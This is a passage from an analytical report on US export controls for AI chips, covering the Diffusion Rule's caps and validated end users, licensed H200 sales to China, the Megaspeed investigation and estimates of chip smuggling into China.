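Because BIS set the cap in TPP, each higher-performance chip used up more of it. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of roughly 56,000, so the same cap allowed only about 14,000 of them. Chips below the threshold did not count, so a country could have imported any number of H20s without using any of its allowance.

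The cap was also the same for every country in the middle group, whether it was India or Malta.

BIS exempted small orders from both the licence requirement and the cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under the exemption, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House said most orders were smaller than that, and many came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with "clearly innocuous purposes". The exemption would have let these buyers buy chips without requiring officials to investigate them.

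But small orders can add up. Ten buyers that each imported 1,700 H100s a year for three years would have had 51,000, slightly more than the national cap. BIS applied the limit to a buyer's ultimate parent company to stop firms from multiplying their allowance by creating subsidiaries. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Still, a seller could not know what its customer had bought elsewhere, and had to rely on the buyer's certificate that it was within the limit.

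### Validated end users

A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance and that can import chips without a licence for each order. The Diffusion Rule created two kinds of VEU for data centres. Companies based in the first group of countries could become universal VEUs, with one approval for sites around the world. Companies based outside the embargoed countries could apply to be national VEUs, with a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build.

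| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences, whole country | 790 million for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million for 2025–27 | Up to 100,000 |
| National VEU, per company in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

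BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sold to a VEU did not count against the national cap. The cap was in effect a limit on buyers that BIS had not vetted. Two national VEUs in one country could eventually have had 640,000 H100s between them, almost 13 times the basic cap.

Universal VEUs had no fixed limit on their total number of chips, but BIS limited where they could put them. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the first group of countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put the equivalent of up to 70,000 in the UAE.

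In return, VEUs had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, and national VEUs also had to list their customers. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that their security met a demanding American government standard for cloud services. BIS prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. VEUs could not have ties to the Chinese military or depend on AI chips from Chinese companies.

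Applicants for national VEU status also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a nearby secure server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chips are close by.

Unlike the Chinese computer buyers of the 1990s, a VEU agreed to audits before it received any chips and could lose its status if it refused one. A national VEU in the middle group also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. However, BIS still relied on promises about use, such as a VEU's duty to ensure that nobody used its chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

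### Objections and the May 2025 decision

American technology companies objected that the caps would reduce their sales without keeping chips from China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones. Microsoft had an interest in the matter because it was building data centres in several of these countries, but the concern was reasonable for the long term. In the short term, China had few good AI chips to export because its own companies could not get enough of them.

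Allied governments disliked their place in the ranking. The European Commission protested on the day the White House announced the rule. Seventeen of the 27 EU members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle group, although goods move freely within the EU. Poland and Portugal are members of NATO, so it was hard to explain why the United States trusted them less than Ireland, which is outside NATO.

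The Trump administration adopted both complaints. BIS said in a press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with paperwork, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This was true of Poland and Malaysia, whose buyers had not needed licences before. But the rule's small-order exemption and presumption of approval would have made many purchases easier for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where sellers had needed a licence for any H100 since 2023.

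In a press release, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, but it left the text in the regulations. A year later, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect, and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

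Some companies may also have mistakenly thought that BIS had suspended the older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting chips abroad.

### Deals with Gulf states

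For 18 months no general rule replaced the caps, and the administration promoted exports instead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software, and the Commerce Department invited proposals under the American AI Exports Program from April to June 2026. The administration negotiated access to large numbers of chips with individual governments. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had pointed out that new restrictions could give Washington leverage in trade talks.

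The most important agreements were with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have cheap energy and large state funds to invest in data centres. The United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025, the month BIS gave up the caps. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state company, each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip counts as one B300, that is nearly 2 billion TPP per company, about two and a half times the basic national cap. The diffusion rule would have let a national VEU have that much by the second quarter of 2026, so the deals were generous but not far outside what the Biden administration had planned for companies it trusted.

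BIS went further for the UAE in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the UAE government (including its armed forces) and a list of approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The list includes G42, its affiliate Core42, and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). All other buyers in the country still need a licence.

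The rule has several safeguards. Every end user in a licence-free sale must be on the approved list, and the controls on prohibited uses and users still apply. BIS judges new applicants partly on their "compliance capabilities and track record", and keeps an export control officer in the country. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Becoming American would make them easier for American authorities to supervise, but it would not affect who rents their chips.

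In explaining the July rule, BIS mentions no cap on the total. Much of the explanation concerns reasons unrelated to chip security, such as the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. An ally's cooperation may well make diversion less likely, but it is not evidence of what happens inside a data centre. The Diffusion Rule at least applied published requirements to every applicant, while a bilateral deal can reflect whatever else the two governments want from each other.

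BIS did not extend the July rule to Saudi Arabia. In October 2026, Nvidia still expected to supply both countries, and one of its executives, Ruth Berry, said in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) that the company remained committed to the region. A month later, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported that trouble at Nvidia could complicate the projects in both countries.

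### What a cap adds and what it demands

A national cap limits the total and also lets officials treat harmless buyers differently. In the simple licensing model, a hospital's small order passes because even complete misuse would do limited harm, and a large data centre's order passes because vetting has reduced the chance of misuse. Officials can then spend their time on the few buyers that want tens of thousands of chips. In January 2026, BIS limited quantities again, this time for H200 sales to China.

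Enforcing the caps would have taken BIS considerable work, because it would have had to add up licensed sales by every exporter to well over a hundred countries. Its totals would still have been too low, because they left out small orders and all chips that arrived before 2025. BIS created a public dashboard to show how much of its allowance each country had used, but last updated it on the day it published the rule.

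The VEU scheme needed skilled auditors more than clerical staff. Large data centres are few and hard to hide, so BIS could plausibly have visited all of them, which it never managed with the supercomputers of the 1990s. But counting the chips in a data centre reveals little about the customers who use them over a network. Operators supplied the customer lists, and BIS would have needed to check who was behind each name.

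BIS also had to be willing to withdraw its approval. An older version of the VEU scheme covered companies in China, and the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS kept AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, on the approved list until December 2024. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to such equipment for more than two years.

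## Licensed H200 sales: a test of case-by-case assurances

The main alternative to a ban is to judge each sale on its facts and accept a buyer's assurances when they seem credible. BIS adopted this policy in January 2026 for Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar power. By May it had approved sales of almost 880,000 chips. Most had still not reached mainland China in November, largely because the Chinese government limited imports. That month Nvidia said it had stopped selling them there.

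### Limits that fit the H200 and the MI325X

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions on 15 January. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and AMD rates its nearest equivalent, the MI325X, at about 1,307 trillion. Their TPPs are therefore:

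H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

MI325X: 1,307 × 16 = 20,912

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is under the TPP limit of 21,000 by less than half a per cent, and the H200 by about 25 per cent. BIS names both chips in the rule, so it almost certainly chose that limit to include AMD's chip as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an existing limit, whereas BIS set this one to fit chips that were already on sale.

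The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It has almost seven times the H20's computing power and reads its memory faster, so it is good at both training and inference. Its TPP is more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so exporters still need a licence to sell it to China.

BIS also says in its summary of the rule that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This discourages manufacturers from designing a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,999.

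### The 50 per cent cap and American supply

The rule requires an exporter to show that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch. BIS states this limit in units in its explanation and in total TPP in the legal text, but the two are equivalent for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.

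The cap on Chinese purchases of a chip is based on American purchases of the same chip, so a chip made only for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero. But the cap applies to each model separately, so Nvidia's sales do not use up AMD's allowance. Representative Moolenaar had wanted to base the cap on America's total computing power rather than on American purchases of the same ageing chip.

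Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for their advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Moolenaar expected this requirement to limit approvals. On the day the rule came out, he wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that a shortage of memory chips was an "immediate challenge" under the new conditions, according to Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The large approvals that followed suggest that BIS did not consider the shortage much of an obstacle, although the exporters' supply figures are not public.

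These conditions protect American customers from shortages. They do nothing to stop a Chinese buyer from misusing a chip.

### Screening buyers and their customers

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses or users, that no company on the Entity List is involved in the sale, and that no such party will have remote access to the chips. It must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers.

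If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter has to list any intended remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter can list only the customers the buyer expects at the time of the application, but a cloud company, like the one that won the military logistics force's contract for GPU time, gains and loses customers all the time.

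BIS also tried to control what happens to models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing needs BIS's approval to share a model's weights with users whom the exporter has not disclosed. It may not give military or Entity List users access to the model. Alibaba and Tencent both run cloud businesses and publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would require them to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s.

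This part of the rule comes closest to addressing the military version of the total-capacity argument, since Chinese military units have asked for systems built on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's commercial models. But it is very hard to enforce, because a large company trains models on several kinds of chip, often in the same data centre, and an outsider cannot tell from the finished model which chips the company used.

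Finally, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each shipment, but the laboratory, not the exporter, must choose the sample. Testing prevents a manufacturer from understating a chip's performance, which was a weakness when factories had to rely on their customers' word, but it doesn't verify anything about the buyer.

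### What officials can check before shipment

| Condition | What officials can check before shipment | What depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | The chip's measured performance | Nothing |
| 50 per cent cap | The exporter's sales records | Nothing |
| American supply | Current stocks and orders | Whether exports delay later American orders |
| No military or weapons use | The buyer's ownership and known links | What the buyer runs on the chips |
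| Customer screening | The written procedure | Whether the buyer's staff follow it |
| Remote users | The names on the list | Who actually uses the chips, and for whom |
| Trained models | Very little | Who receives the weights or uses the model |
| Physical security | The description of the site | Whether the chips stay there |

Officials can fully check before shipment only the conditions that concern the chip and the exporter's sales. The conditions that would prevent misuse depend on the buyer, whose assurances often reach officials through the exporter. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The rule does not require anyone to visit the data centre after delivery, but BIS can attach further conditions to a licence.

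BIS was also short of staff for this work. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs it, told a House hearing in July 2026 that its enforcement unit was overburdened, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. He was defending a request for another $215 million.

It is also unclear how much exporters know about military use. Congressional investigators interviewed Jensen Huang on 1 December, after he had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said repeatedly that he was not familiar with military uses of Nvidia's technology, including by its customers, and would defer to the government. The summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, which is hostile to Huang, and he said that Nvidia's general counsel was responsible for compliance. But if the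 company's lawyers knew no more than he did, the government was relying on Nvidia to certify that a buyer was not military while Nvidia was relying on the government to know.

### The 25 per cent charge

Trump also demanded a share of the sales in return for permission to sell the H200. Nvidia agreed to give the government 25 per cent, up from the 15 per cent agreed for the H20. The January rule does not mention the charge. A presidential proclamation from the same week imposed it as an import duty on chips of this class that pass through the United States on their way elsewhere. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, but the testing condition requires them to enter the United States before going to China. The arrangement avoids an explicit tax on exports, which critics of the H20 deal said the Constitution forbids.

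The charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H200, refusing an order for 10,000 chips costs the Treasury $75 million. The official reviewing the order is supposed to consider only whether the sale is safe, but the official's superiors may also consider the revenue.

### The licence records

The government normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish records of the H200 and MI325X applications, under a provision that allows disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest. It announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

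Exporters had asked to sell about 3.44 million chips to China. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so BIS had approved more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed India or Poland over three years.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the figures for some of the largest buyers:

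| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | On the Pentagon's list, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | Not named |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | Yes |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | Not named |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | Not named |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | Yes |

The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, for companies as different as a ride-hailing service and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which sought chips for general AI computing. It looks more like a standard ceiling than an assessment of each buyer's needs. If so, the ceiling applied separately to each manufacturer's sales to a buyer, because Tencent and ByteDance each received approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD.

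The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it believes contribute to China's military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

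The overlap is awkward for BIS but does not prove that officials broke the rule. The Pentagon's list mainly restricts the department's own purchasing, and the January conditions refer to different lists. Bloomberg Law also found that the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Still, the Pentagon normally helps review export licences, and its evidence for listing these companies probably did not all appear in the few months after the approvals. The reviewers either lacked that evidence or had it and did not consider it a reason to refuse.

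The committee was more troubled by two intermediaries in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. Its chairman, Brian Mast, called them "fake companies" and suspected they were smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported earlier in November that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company answered CNBC's request for comment. Mast spoke of what it would mean "if BIS approved" sales to them, which does not establish that it did. A licensing officer could discover an empty office before shipment without learning how the buyer would use the chips.

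Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. Some of those ratings may have been right. But if exporters give the same rating to Alibaba and to a company with an empty office, the rating cannot help an official tell them apart. Exporters also have little reason to rate the risk higher, since that would invite a refusal.

### The replies, and pressure on reviewers

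A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, and that several government agencies were consulted on decisions. AMD said it complied with export control law. Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and authorised. Its spokesman John Rizzo added that the review had taken "more than half a year" and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The review can't have taken that long for all the approvals, because BIS had approved the 879,868 chips within about five months of Trump's announcement.

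The strongest defence came from Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who noted that BIS had approved only about one in four of the chips requested and so was not "approving everything they got willy nilly". This is a fair point, but some of the other chips may have been in applications that were still pending, and buyers who expect rationing have reason to request more than they need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also saw no need for further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

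Around the time the records were published, a report raised doubts about the reviewers' independence. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources are anonymous, and the pressure they describe may have come after the approvals in the May records.

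The case for individual review assumes that officials will refuse a sale if the facts are bad. If their superiors want approvals, officials will find it easier to accept a doubtful assurance, and outsiders cannot see this happening while the files are secret. Still, a senior official may have good reasons to overrule a cautious colleague, and a quick decision is not necessarily wrong.

### Beijing's own limits

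Few H200s reached China in the months after the United States approved their sale. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had been delivered. In mid-July Kessler described exports so far as "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. By then the approved buyers also included a unit of ZTE, a telecommunications company that had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran.

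The Chinese government was holding the chips back through its own approval system. In August it began admitting some case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

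Beijing wanted to avoid depending on American technology. Its officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, the use that American controls were mainly designed to prevent, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

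Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Small quantities had also entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Hardly any had arrived even in Hong Kong by mid-July, so most of the stockpile must have built up during that quarter or just after it. If the $2.4 billion paid for all 600,000 chips, each cost only $4,000. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000, which is much closer to the reported deliveries to internet companies. Nvidia may not yet have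 counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and expected no more licensed sales. Beijing's restrictions and the investigations in Congress gave it commercial and political reasons to stop. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

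If the total-capacity argument is right, the approvals were a serious mistake, though Beijing happened to limit their effects. The delays also complicate Huang's case for licensed sales. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes these sales as preserving American influence, but the Chinese government evidently foresaw dependence on American chips and rationed them to prevent it.

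### Whether buyers kept their promises

The episode provides almost no evidence about whether Chinese buyers keep their promises. The May records list the chips as "approved, not shipped", so they cannot show whether buyers misused them. By early December, the first buyers had held their chips for less than four months. Even several years without a known violation would be weak evidence, because American officials still cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent.

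Buyers had a growing incentive to break their promises. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server. A company that had bought licensed chips at close to the normal price could resell them at a large profit to a buyer BIS would have refused. The indirect shipments into the mainland carry a similar risk. If licensed chips were among them, the intermediaries who got them past Chinese customs may also have diverted them from the buyers named on the licences.

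The records are more useful as evidence of how officials review assurances. They show that exporters asked for far more chips than BIS approved, that BIS approved large sales to companies the Pentagon regards as military, and that exporters' risk ratings did not distinguish between applications. They do not show why officials accepted some buyers and refused others. The license denials that BIS says it gave to Congress could help explain this if they include the reasons. If officials mostly refused buyers because of evidence about their owners, customers or past conduct, then individual review was separating buyers in a way that a performance threshold cannot. If they mostly cut large orders down to 75,000 chips, the policy was closer to a quota, and the buyers' assurances had little effect on the result.

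## Megaspeed, smuggling and chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted AI chips from an American seller can still use them in two ways. Someone else can buy the chips in a third country and send them to China (diversion), or the company can rent chips in a data centre abroad over a network (remote access). Diversion without a licence has broken American rules since October 2022. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for large-scale rentals. The change followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and is now under criminal investigation.

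### The headquarters requirement

At first the chip controls covered only shipments to China and Macau, so a Shanghai company could order H100s for a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in its October 2023 rule. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

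The requirement later became hard to find in the regulations. According to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a law firm's note, the requirement began as an end-user control covering both bands of AI chips, and in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part on the most powerful chips elsewhere. BIS gave up the Diffusion Rule that May but did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement was still "in full force", in the words of *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

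To comply, a seller has to know who ultimately owns its customer and where that owner is based, which can't be learned from the chip's specifications. A buyer that wants to avoid the requirement needs an owner outside China, at least on paper, which is why investigators are interested in who owns Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed's owners and purchases

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, traces its history through Singapore's company register. The company was founded in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, and in March 2023 it took its present name and passed to Huang Le Limited. In November 2023, a newly created Singapore company called Swiftdata became its sole owner. The headquarters requirement took effect that same month, though this may be a coincidence.

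The register lists Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters from The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

Bloomberg, cited by Liang, calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that would buy about 150,000 chips, though some of the money must have paid for servers and networking. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because deals can include orders that the seller never delivers.

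Whether these sales were legal depended largely on who owned the buyer. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in Singapore, sellers could ship it any number of chips for use in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. If the parent was really in China, they needed a licence for every shipment of restricted chips after November 2023, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

### The investigation and the November 2026 listing

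EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarises a short history of the case that the US Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the case, which Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes as a criminal investigation.

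BIS took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later and BIS announced the listing within hours of his return.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, telling CNBC that "many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. These reasons have little to do with evidence. An end-user control can take effect only as quickly as officials decide whom to list, and here they had a diplomatic reason to wait.

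The listing covers Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. According to Liang, Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian affiliates. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any chips had been diverted.

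Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to products made abroad. BIS rejected this reading and is probably right. The foreign direct product rule already brings the most powerful chips under American jurisdiction wherever they are made, so a licence requirement for "all items subject to the EAR" covers them. McGuire's argument is stronger for less powerful chips made in foreign factories, which that rule may not cover.

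Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company says it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had made its own inquiries and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. The two departments' joint statement does not accuse Nvidia of anything. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

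The public record so far establishes that Megaspeed bought a lot of Nvidia hardware, that its ownership is obscure, and that American officials were worried enough to investigate and eventually list it. Whether any chips went to China is still unproven. A full census of Megaspeed's chips could help settle that if someone independent compared it with Nvidia's sales records, but it would not show who had been renting them. Megaspeed could have kept every chip in Malaysia and rented them all to a Chinese company, and the renting itself would probably have been lawful before November 2026.

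### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers hide their cargo from customs, so every estimate of the total relies on indirect evidence. The most careful early attempt was *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They used press investigations and other scattered evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The width of that range reflects how little anyone knew.

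Drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or a little over 130,000 a year. Buyers on the unofficial market usually pay more than $30,000, so the real number would be lower. Still, the estimate is close to Grunewald and Fist's median, and the two rest on partly different evidence.

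In late 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put smuggled capacity at more than 1.5 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and analysts now often measure data centres by the power they draw. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, networking and cooling is included, and a newer chip such as the B300 needs about 2. On those assumptions:

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 million chips

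1.5 gigawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 750,000 chips

If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers have brought roughly as many chips into China as BIS had licensed for sale there by May 2026, and the smuggled chips were not bound by Washington's performance limits or Beijing's import quotas. SemiAnalysis's figure is much higher than the 2025 estimates suggest, even after allowing for another year or two of trade. The difference could reflect real growth in smuggling or a different method. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to clients, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce the figure.

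Nvidia has disputed that smuggling matters much. Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and argued that the newest systems were too large and heavy to smuggle. Nvidia has also said that a data centre built from smuggled parts is a poor investment because the company does not service them. The second argument is better, because smuggled chips probably do less work than the same number of licensed ones. Their owners have to manage without Nvidia's support and may have to assemble clusters from mixed lots.

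### Prosecutions

The claim that there was no evidence did not last long. The Justice Department announced four large cases between August 2025 and March 2026.

| Where and when announced | Goods, according to prosecutors | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars, sent through Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged |
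| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent through Malaysia and Thailand; authorities stopped two later shipments | Four people charged |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, shipped or prepared for shipment | One man and his company had pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion sold to a South-East Asian company, with at least $510 million worth sent on to China within weeks | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |

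Only the guilty plea in Texas is an admission. The rest are allegations, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

Prosecutors say that in each case someone lied about who would receive the goods. In Florida, the buyer was a company registered as an estate agency that had never sold a house. In New York, the defendants allegedly displayed replica servers so that inspectors would count the right number of machines. In a similar case, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about the end user of servers worth about $390 million, some of which may have contained Nvidia chips.

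These cases include only the smuggling that was caught, so they can't establish the total, but they help test the estimates. At $30,000 per chip, the goods in the Texas case come to about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's median for a single year. The $510 million in the New York case would come to about 17,000. If one group did move that many in a few weeks of 2025, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range, 10,000 chips for all of 2024, looks too low as a guide to later years.

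### End-use checks today

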